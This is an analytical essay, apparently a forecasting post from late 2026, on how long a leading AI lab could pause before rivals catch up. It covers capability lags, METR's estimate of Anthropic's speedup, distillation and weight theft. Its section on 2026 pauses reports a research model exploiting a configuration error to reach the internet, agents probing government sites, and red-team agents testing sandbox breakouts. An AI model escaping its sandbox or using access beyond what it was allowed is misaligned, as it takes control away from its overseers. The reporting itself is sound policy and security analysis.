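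A more recent estimate compares closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is close to a comparison of the United States and China. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open models were four months and eight points behind on average from January to May 2026. This test is lenient because it counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the average lag is six months.

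The table shows Epoch AI's scores for some leading public models in late May 2026. The last column gives how long before 28 May a better model first appeared.

| Developer | Model | Release date | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 | 2.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 | 3.2 |
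| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 | 3.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 | 6.3 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 149.9 | 9.7 |

The four American companies are within four months of each other, and their scores are uncertain enough that the order could be wrong. Tiny differences in score can also change the lags by months. GLM-5.1 scores 149.94, just below GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and scores 150.00. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point higher, its lag would have been at least two months shorter, because no model better than GPT-5 came out before October.

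Revising old scores can change a lag just as much. Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries treats models within one point as equal. Epoch AI's original scores put every Chinese model more than a point below OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old in mid-December 2025. Its later scores put DeepSeek-V3.2 0.8 points below o3. That revision alone would cut China's lag at the time from eight months to just over four.

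The measured gap also depends on the index. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier on the ECI. On an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. That index gives 58% of its weight to AI agents and short coding tasks, which Kimi K3 is good at. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 still trailed an OpenAI model that was seven months old.

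News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index puts the top Chinese models 2.7% behind the top American ones, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) puts the difference at around 3%, the lowest on record. These percentages are hard to convert into time. For example, adding 100 to every ECI score would shrink an eight-point gap from 5% to 3% but leave all the lags unchanged. On a chess-style rating scale, *US vs China frontier model Elo over time* (tomwong001) finds a gap of about 450 points, at which the stronger chess player would score about 93% of the available points. The lag there is six to nine months, so a lag of a few months can look small or large depending on the scale.

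In a November 2026 passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are within a few months of each other most of the time, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. The 6–12 month figure describes the largest leads, so it is compatible with Epoch AI's lower averages. Unlike outsiders, Amodei knows his own company's unreleased models. But he was also arguing that a six-week delay is a serious sacrifice, and a close race makes the delay look more serious.

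### From a lag to a catch-up time

All these lags are calendar leads, and turning them into catch-up times requires a forecast of the rival's speed.

Data from spring 2026 allow a rough comparison between the calendar lead and projected catch-up times. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which has an estimated ECI score of 161. GLM-5.1, the best Chinese model at that point, came out the same day. The calendar lead was eight months, the time since the American frontier had passed GLM-5.1's level. In the projections discussed earlier, Moonshot reaches 161 after 8.6 months and Z.ai after 8.8. Extending the trend for the best Chinese models as a group gives 11 months, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4.

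On these projections, Chinese developers would cross the gap at 73–93% of the speed American developers did. This is weak evidence of how fast they would catch up during a pause, because the projections extrapolate from past trends and don't account for what Chinese developers would lose if American companies stopped producing new work for them to learn from.

The lag and the forecast should also be measured from the same date. Kimi K3's lag in July was about five months. The forecast catch-up time of almost nine months is counted from April, so Moonshot's projected date was only about five months after Kimi K3's release.

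### How much faster Anthropic is moving

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed public evidence that a leading company has sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

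The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. We can't infer from either explanation how fast the other companies are moving.

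*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration in AI progress. METR estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on less well-defined work may have sped up less.

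Readers can't check much of this. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could share its overall conclusions about risk and disclose which findings depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other AI developers. This is a plausible reason for a company worried about its lead, but the redactions also keep outsiders from judging how large that lead is.

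In the public version of an earlier document, from August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

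### What a doubling does to the gap

If a leader's rate of progress doubled in October 2025 and stayed at the new speed, a six-month lead a year later would contain twelve months of progress at the old pace. The capability gap would have doubled, though the calendar lead had not changed. The catch-up time depends on whether the rival also speeds up when it reaches the same capability levels. All figures in the table are in months.

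| Calendar lead | Gap, at the old pace | Catch-up time if the rival also doubles its speed | If it reaches 1.5 times the old pace | If it stays at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 12 | 24 | 12 | 16 | 24 |

Watching whether the lag grows is little help at first in telling which column applies, because a rival that is months behind reaches the faster stretch months after the leader.

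A rival that was eight months behind in October 2025 would easily keep pace until June 2026, because it would be crossing levels that the leader crossed before the acceleration. It would then reach the levels that the leader crossed at double speed. If the rival also doubled its speed at that point, it would still be eight months behind in October 2026, but if it couldn't speed up at all, it would be ten months behind.

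If the leader in these two cases stops in October 2026, the first rival catches up in eight months and the second in 20. Their measured lags so far differ by only two months, and Epoch AI's revision of its scores changed China's lag by more than that. Even with accurate lags from 2026, a leader would therefore know very little about how long it could pause.

### Evidence on the rivals' speed

The record of Chinese lags supports contradictory conclusions. If catching up means scoring at least as high, China's lag was about eight months in mid-December 2025, six in late May 2026, and between four and five by July, with Kimi K3. If the July lag was at the lower end of that range, Chinese developers had taken seven months to cover capability levels that took American developers ten and a half, so they were about one and a half times as fast at the same capability.

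By the end of November, the outlook had changed. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind American ones because of export controls, Chinese chip technology that is still maturing, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). If the lag had already reached nine months by then, Chinese developers would have averaged about 92% of the American speed since the previous December. A single strong release in July is enough to make Chinese developers look much faster than American ones instead of slightly slower.

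Trends for individual companies are no steadier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that Anthropic gains 25 ECI points a year, Z.ai 16.2, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. At these rates, Moonshot improves 97% as fast as OpenAI but 55% as fast as Anthropic. If Mythos Preview is excluded, Anthropic's rate drops to 18.1 points a year, and Moonshot improves 76% as fast. On the Artificial Analysis index, by contrast, the leading Chinese companies have improved faster than the American ones since about autumn 2025. This may be because they focused on the well-known tests that make up the index.

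Computing power could help settle the question, since a rival has a good chance of repeating the leader's speed if it has as much research compute as the leader had at the same capability level. Parrack's estimate that a leading American company has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart suggests that the Chinese company would be slower. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) also describes Chinese AI as drastically limited by export controls, with many data centres running on smuggled chips, but gives no figures for individual Chinese developers.

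More compute doesn't guarantee faster progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Google had almost as many AI chips as Microsoft and Amazon combined, and xAI had built two very large data centres in record time. Second Thoughts still judged both companies to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic, which it found too close to call.

Epoch AI's estimates for single training runs suggest that a follower may need much less compute than the leader to reach a similar level, so a small training budget doesn't necessarily mean a long lag. xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 120 times as much compute as DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out five months later and scores one point lower. OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute for GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later and scores four to five points lower. The compute estimates for the American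 models are speculative.

But a training run is only the last step of a research programme. The compute available for experiments probably matters more for research speed, and companies rarely disclose it. METR examined only Anthropic, and nobody has published a comparable assessment of Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek, so there is no direct measurement of how fast any of them would advance with models as good as Anthropic's. The available estimates range from about half the leader's speed to one and a half times it, so closing a six-month calendar lead could take anywhere from four months to a year.

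### What companies keep inside

All the lags above compare models that outsiders can test or whose scores they can estimate. Companies also have unreleased models, and counting these can change which company leads. In the table for May 2026, Anthropic is three months behind OpenAI. But Anthropic's staff had been able to use a version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it, and most customers still couldn't use it. Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 would put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, which has 159.4, although the 90% range for that estimate starts at 158.

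Internal models also show changes in the pace of progress that public models don't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) That pattern no longer fits once the internal models are included. Mowshowitz also quotes Peter Wildeford, who says that companies can get more out of the same model than outsiders can because they can run it with far more computing power.

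Suppose each company's hidden progress is the time, along the leader's path, between its best public model and its best internal one. Then

actual lead = lead between public models + leader's hidden progress − rival's hidden progress

The leader knows the first two terms but has to guess the third. If it leaves out the third, it compares its own unreleased model with the rival's public one and overestimates its lead.

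For example, a company's public model might be one month ahead of a domestic rival's, and its internal model two months ahead of its public one, which puts the company three months ahead of the rival's public model. If the rival's hidden progress is equally likely to be anything from zero to three months, the company's actual lead is a month and a half on average. If the company pauses for that long and the rival repeats its path at the same speed, the rival has a 50% chance of passing it during the pause. To keep that chance to 10%, the company would have to resume after about nine days.

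A cautious leader therefore has to plan on a low estimate of its lead. It can extend the pause later if it sees that the rival isn't catching up. A leader that overestimates its lead may find out only when the rival announces a better model, which the rival may already have been using in its own research for weeks.

For an American company worried about China, the errors partly cancel out. American developers test their models for safety much more thoroughly before release, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that this could add another month to the gap. Second Thoughts puts the Chinese lag at around eight months, longer than the usual estimate of three to six, because Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in real use. Epoch AI also notes that open models tend to do worse on tests that aren't public. This suggests that the public figures understate the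 American lead. But a company that paused for eight months on this basis would lose its lead if the four-month estimate was right.

Better information would allow longer pauses. In the domestic example, if the company learned that its rival had only half a month of hidden progress, it could pause for two and a half months instead of nine days. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, mainly so that they can check its safety practices. Evaluators with access to two competing companies could also compare their internal models and report the lag in months without revealing how either company built its models.

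## How copying and theft change the catch-up time

A rival can avoid repeating some of the research that put the leader ahead by reading the leader's papers, training on its models' answers, hiring its staff, or stealing its algorithms or finished models. A pause stops the leader from producing anything new to copy, but rivals can still copy or steal what it has already produced.

### Five ways to cross a gap

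The easiest thing to copy is the knowledge that an approach works. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives the example of Anthropic's heavy investment in coding agents, which competitors copied when they could see it was starting to work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how several companies built reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, within months of OpenAI's first one. Some used several times less training compute.

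Published methods spare a rival some failed experiments, but the rival still has to do research. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Even a rival that understood a new method the day it was released might need three months to train a model with it.

Distillation transfers skills more directly. When developers trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 72% for R1 itself. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 34%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation lets a company get close to frontier capabilities with several times less compute, but probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

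If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute does research at about 32% of the leader's speed and needs about 19 months to close a six-month calendar lead. If distillation triples the rival's effective compute, its speed rises to about 55% of the leader's and it needs about 11 months. This probably overstates the speedup because it treats all the savings as extra research compute, though CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that distillation frees Chinese developers' own chips for other work.

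Researchers who leave the leader for a competitor take their skills and knowledge of the leader's methods with them. Epoch AI finds that early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power, and guesses that this is part of why most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. Hiring is therefore probably a bigger risk between American companies than from American companies to Chinese ones. A pause might lead more researchers to leave, since some will want to keep building stronger models.

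A rival that steals the leader's algorithms skips the research needed to find them, but it still has to train the model. If it steals the weights, it can skip the training too.

| Channel | Effect on the rival | After the leader stops |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Faster research | Old papers remain useful, but the leader adds no new capability work |
| Distillation | Some skills almost at once, and savings on compute | Continues, up to about the level of the best model the rival can use |
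| Hired staff | Faster research | Continues, but new hires know of no later advances |
| Stolen algorithms | Removes research but not training | Continues until the rival has everything useful |
| Stolen weights | Removes the gap up to the stolen model's level | Possible throughout the pause |

Epoch AI points out that copying mainly helps a company catch up, and that overtaking the frontier requires new ideas. This is less reassuring for a leader that has paused than for one that keeps advancing, because the paused leader can pause only until a rival catches up.

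### Distillation by Chinese developers

Companies can count the requests that reach their models, so there is more public evidence about distillation than about hiring or theft. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models.

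The Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* concludes that DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. It estimates that the other two companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, or fragments of text. By comparison, the American open model Olmo 3 used a dataset of 20 billion tokens for one stage of its training. The article concludes that the two companies' data could meaningfully improve a model, but that it probably wasn't crucial and that its effect would probably be hard to express in months of lag.

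US security agencies think distillation matters much more. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies allege that Moonshot used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. *US agencies accuse six Chinese AI firms* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that the agencies think distillation saved Chinese companies billions of dollars and years of engineering work. Saving years of engineering work doesn't necessarily shorten the lag by the same number of years, because many engineers can work at once.

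Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, saying that distillation is common practice and that some American companies have distilled Chinese models. Sources also disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. In AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, an American official says that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner (2026), in Senate testimony, called distillation a clear boost but said that several other factors were at least as important.

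Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model when it came out in July 2026, is a useful test of how much distillation helps. Moonshot says that new architecture and better training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* takes the release as evidence that distillation played at most a relatively small part. The Decoder quotes Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind, who thinks distillation alone can't explain the results. *On Kimi K3* agrees that distillation is far from a full explanation, and notes that the model's score is exactly on the existing Chinese trend. That makes a sudden gain from distilling Fable 5 unlikely. Distillation could still be important, because earlier Chinese models may have depended on it too, in which case the trend already includes its effect.

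### Attempts to stop distillation

American companies have tried to cut off this source of progress. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs for building competing models. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies majority-owned by entities in restricted regions such as China, wherever those companies are located. The September 2026 advisory recommends giving worse answers to accounts that are almost certainly malicious.

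These measures have had limited success. A House committee found that Chinese users kept their access even after American developers tightened their controls, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A block also has to work against every Chinese developer. CNAS points out that once one of them has distilled an American model, the others can distil from that company's model instead.

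The crackdown on distillation has had no clear effect on the lag so far. Ten months after Anthropic's ban, Interconnects estimated that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from six to nine. In November, Ahmed reported that the gap might be wider. If so, the crackdown may be part of the reason, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the chip shortage.

### Theft of the leader's weights

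There is much less evidence about theft. Toner warns that American AI companies are vulnerable to cyber intrusions and insiders. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence services have deeply penetrated all of them, but acknowledges that little is public. The likelihood of a theft is still a guess, but it is easier to work out how a theft would affect a pause.

Suppose the leader in the running example is 2.5 research-years ahead and stops. A rival that steals its weights that day skips the whole catch-up time. That would have been three months if the rival had matched the leader's earlier speed, or thirty months if it had worked without AI. The larger the gap, the more progress the rival gains from the same effort at theft. The rival also gets a much better research assistant, although it needs enough chips to run the model.

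A theft before the pause closes less of the gap. If the rival steals the weights a month before the pause, it still has to cover the leader's last month of progress, or 0.83 research-years. At five research-years per year, that takes two months. A leader that keeps working builds better models than the stolen one, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027 after China steals Agent-2. During a full pause, the leader's best model stays the same, so a rival can steal it at any time before the pause ends.

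This limits how much time even an enormous gap can provide. Let T be the catch-up time without theft and h the rate of theft, assumed constant. On average, the leader stays ahead for

expected time ahead = (1 − e^(−hT)) / h

The table gives this time in months for three rivals in the running example. The monthly chances of theft are invented.

| Chance of theft per month | T = 3 months | T = 6 months | T = 30 months |
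|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 6.0 | 30.0 |
| 2% | 2.9 | 5.7 | 22.5 |
| 5% | 2.8 | 5.2 | 15.3 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 4.4 | 9.1 |

If a rival would need three months to catch up without theft, a 10% monthly chance of theft hardly changes the average catch-up time. If it would need thirty months, the same chance cuts the average by more than two-thirds. Doubling the thirty months to sixty would then add less than half a month to the average, while reducing the monthly chance of theft to 2% instead would add more than 13 months. A leader with a large gap therefore gains more from better security than from widening the gap. It can also improve its security at the start of the pause to lower the risk for the remaining months.

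A theft can end the pause suddenly, which an average catch-up time doesn't reflect. A safety team that has planned thirty months of work could lose its lead in the second week, and might not find out until the rival releases a model.

### Would a pause also slow the followers?

A rival that depends more on copying should slow down more when the leader stops producing things to copy. Kokotajlo argues that slowing American development is the most effective way to slow China's. One reason the AI Futures Project gives for the US to start with domestic regulation is that Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal.

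Kokotajlo tentatively suggests requiring American companies to use 80% of their compute for serving customers and only 20% for research and training. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25–50% and let China catch up only a little.

As an example of the spillover equation, suppose the leader and two possible rivals all advance at 5 research-years per year, with both rivals 2.5 research-years behind. The first rival makes 2 research-years of progress a year by itself and gets the other 3 from the leader's ideas. The second does all its own research. The leader then halves its speed.

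| Months after the leader slows | Dependent rival's speed | Dependent rival's gap | Independent rival's speed | Independent rival's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 24 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 5.0 | Rival is 2.5 ahead |

The independent rival catches up after a year, while the dependent one never does, so Kokotajlo's claim holds for a rival that gets most of its progress from the leader. But the dependent rival slows only because it has fewer ideas left to absorb as the gap narrows. After a year it has closed 60% of the gap. If the leader then had to stop completely, the rival would catch up in about five months, compared with nine at the start.

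It is disputed whether Chinese developers are more like the first rival or the second. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that losing access to American models wouldn't hamper them much. Developers use distilled data mostly to give a model a first grasp of a kind of problem. The largest gains then come from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at problems that a computer can mark. Another company's outputs are little use at that stage. DeepSeek showed in its original R1 work that a model could learn to reason this way without any examples to start from, though less efficiently. Chinese companies could also pay Chinese experts to write training data, as American companies pay theirs, but they distil because it is cheaper.

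This is a good argument that Chinese developers can keep improving models by known methods, but a weaker one that they will develop the next method. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, the scaling laws that guide their training, and reasoning models. AsiaOne reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who trained a Qwen model on answers from OpenAI's o1, warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

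The length of the slowdown therefore matters. In a pause of three to six months, a rival can keep using methods it already knows, and the lack of new American ideas may hardly affect it. Over several years, it might have to find the next big idea itself. The claim is more convincing for a long, nationwide slowdown than for one company's short pause, especially since other American companies would keep producing ideas while that company paused.

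Rivals can also catch up by distilling the models that a paused company continues to sell. The company can limit this by keeping its best model internal. Suppose a rival is 2.5 research-years behind, advances 2 research-years a year by itself, and moves twice as fast when it can distil a stronger model. If the leader has released its best model, the rival catches up in seven and a half months. If the best public model is one research-year behind the internal one, the rival takes four and a half months to match the public model and another six to match the internal one, for a total of ten and a half months. Without distillation, it would need 15 months. *America First* similarly suggests that American companies could slow the release of new capabilities more than their internal progress, which would slow Chinese developers and preserve the American lead. However, safety researchers would still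 have to deal with increasingly strong internal models.

### Matching China's pace

Greenblatt and Larsen advise a leader with poor security to slow down early. This advice applies mainly when American companies have agreed among themselves to slow down and China's own research is so slow that most of its progress comes from leaks. The leader then loses almost nothing by slowing down, and the roadmap suggests advancing only as fast as China would by default, a strategy Greenblatt and Larsen call "China match".

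Suppose the leader is five research-years short of the level at which it plans to hand its safety research over to AI, and the rival always has a copy of the leader's best model from a month ago. At 10 research-years per year, the leader reaches the handover level in six months. If it slows to the 2 research-years per year that the rival could manage alone, it takes 30 months. The rival is a month behind in both cases, so slowing down gives the leader 24 more months for safety work without reducing its calendar lead. The leader might slow down without ever stopping completely, or it might match the rival's pace up to the handover level and then use its remaining lead to pause there.

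Leaks reduce what the leader loses by slowing down, but they also raise the slowest speed at which it can stay ahead, because a rival with stolen models can use them to speed up its own research. If Parrack is right that a leading American company would be 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart with equally good models, the rival could manage about 5.3 research-years per year on its own. At that speed, the leader would reach the handover level in about 11 months, only five months later than if it raced.

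Nobody can observe how fast Chinese developers would move without American work to copy. *America First* proposes measuring what share of each foreign model's capabilities comes from public American models, but no such measure exists yet. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that smuggled chips and stolen technology could leave China only one to two years behind instead of four to five. If so, China may progress slowly on its own, but the estimate doesn't separate the effect of stolen technology from that of smuggled chips.

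If the leader overestimates the rival's own speed, assuming 5.3 when it is really 2, it reaches the handover level 19 months earlier than necessary and loses that time for safety work. If it underestimates the speed, assuming 2 when it is really 5.3, a rival one month behind overtakes it in less than three weeks. A leader that wants to try this strategy should therefore slow down gradually and watch whether the rival slows too.

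## Pauses and delays at AI companies in 2026

A leading AI company has to slow down to find out how its rivals would respond. In 2026, OpenAI stopped training some of its models at least twice. Anthropic delayed a training run and promised to wait before using new models for research. Both companies gave safety as the reason.

### OpenAI's summer slowdown

OpenAI's first pause of the summer affected the use of a model, not its training. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model built to work on one task for a long time. When some staff tried it, it failed in ways the company's tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access. OpenAI restored limited access after writing new tests and starting to monitor the model's whole sequence of actions. If researchers had been using the model to improve later ones, the pause was in effect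 an unplanned waiting period.

The next day, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Some of that training had restarted by then, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

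Another reason, besides the break-in, was that OpenAI thought Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the level of hacking ability that its safety rules call "critical". A model at that level can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI had already said on 7 August that it would pause any work on Astra that lacked stronger security controls.

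It isn't clear when the two weeks began. OpenAI didn't answer questions about when the slowdown started, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). 财联社 infers that it started at least two weeks before the announcement, in early August or earlier.

The new monitoring may slow OpenAI down for longer than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. If half of the company's research compute goes to running such models, the same research needs 10% more compute. If research speed also grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, OpenAI's research becomes almost 5% slower, a loss of about 17 days a year.

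### The September pause

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). This was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

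OpenAI used the time to cut off internet access and test its defences. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run code on other people's systems. Eleven days was enough for some useful security work, but finding and fixing software flaws is much more routine than working out whether a model is deceiving its developers.

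On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI also delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

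The August hold on a large run attracted the least attention of these stops but may have been the longest. If the run didn't start until 1 October, the hold lasted more than six weeks, slightly longer than the minimum delay Anthropic announced two months later.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, although no incident had prompted the delay. In the essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had decided these models needed better alignment and security than it then had. The delay was meant to improve both, especially the security of its model weights. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

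Anthropic's delay applies to pretraining, not to all its research and development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026), and customers keep access to the current models. But Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running models efficiently) to safety projects, according to Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). That could slow its capability research more than the delayed run does. The three teams would lose about a fifth of their staff if they had 500 people between them, but only about a twentieth if they had 2,000.

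Anthropic's 14-day waiting period applies to each new model that advances the frontier of capabilities. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a small first step. The law he proposes would set an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic hasn't adopted the longer period unilaterally, and under its own rule the company judges which models advance the frontier.

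### Too little, or a real sacrifice?

Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial, while Lifland thinks safety needs many years of slowdown. They disagree partly about what to measure. Amodei measures how long a training run is delayed. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level arrives, and Lifland estimates that the delay moves that date by only two to three days.

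Häggström is harsher. In September, he compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he likened Amodei's proposals to slowing to 50. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed 50 to 85. He thinks the driver should stop. In his view, a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, even if its competitors don't. This position is called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

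A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the delay gives the opposing argument. Suppose the chance that all goes well is 80% if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly but 60% if another company does. If Anthropic has a 50% chance of being first, the overall chance is 70%. Stopping for good would lower it to 60%, unless it made the other companies' AI safer, which is the case for dropping out of the race. Supporters of SURA could also reply that the 20-point gap is too generous to Anthropic.

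The same figures also apply to a shorter delay. If waiting cut Anthropic's chance of being first from 50% to 40%, safety work during the delay would have to raise its own figure from 80% to 85% to break even. A delay that sets the company back only two or three days would hardly change its chance of being first, so even a small safety gain would justify it. The delay could plausibly improve security, because nobody can steal a model's weights before the model exists. Anthropic could therefore have been right to delay even if critics are correct that the delay gains very little time.

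Others doubt that the delay slowed Anthropic down. Another commenter asks whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the announced delay was a normal gap between runs. A third replies that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim this public. That is some reassurance, but employees may disagree about what counts as a delay.

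Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay appeared, 11 days after they began trading. This is weak evidence that investors didn't see the announcement as bad news, since share prices can rise for many reasons. Investors may have seen the delay as a way to avoid a costly accident.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes but not always does the right thing when it is against its own interests. He considers even the best safety practices it presents as a model for others "woefully inadequate".

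OpenAI's summer pause met similar suspicion. 财联社 described such announcements as the latest fashion among American AI companies for showing off their models' capabilities. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, collects doubts from readers online. Some saw the pause as marketing, while others worried that companies could use a safety pause to explain a training run that had gone badly, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

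OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Its quarterly revenue had grown 18%, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some shareholders wanted it to catch up with Anthropic. This pressure would make a real pause more expensive, but it would also give OpenAI more reason to use one as an excuse, so it doesn't show whether the pause was real.

### Why none of these cases measures catch-up time

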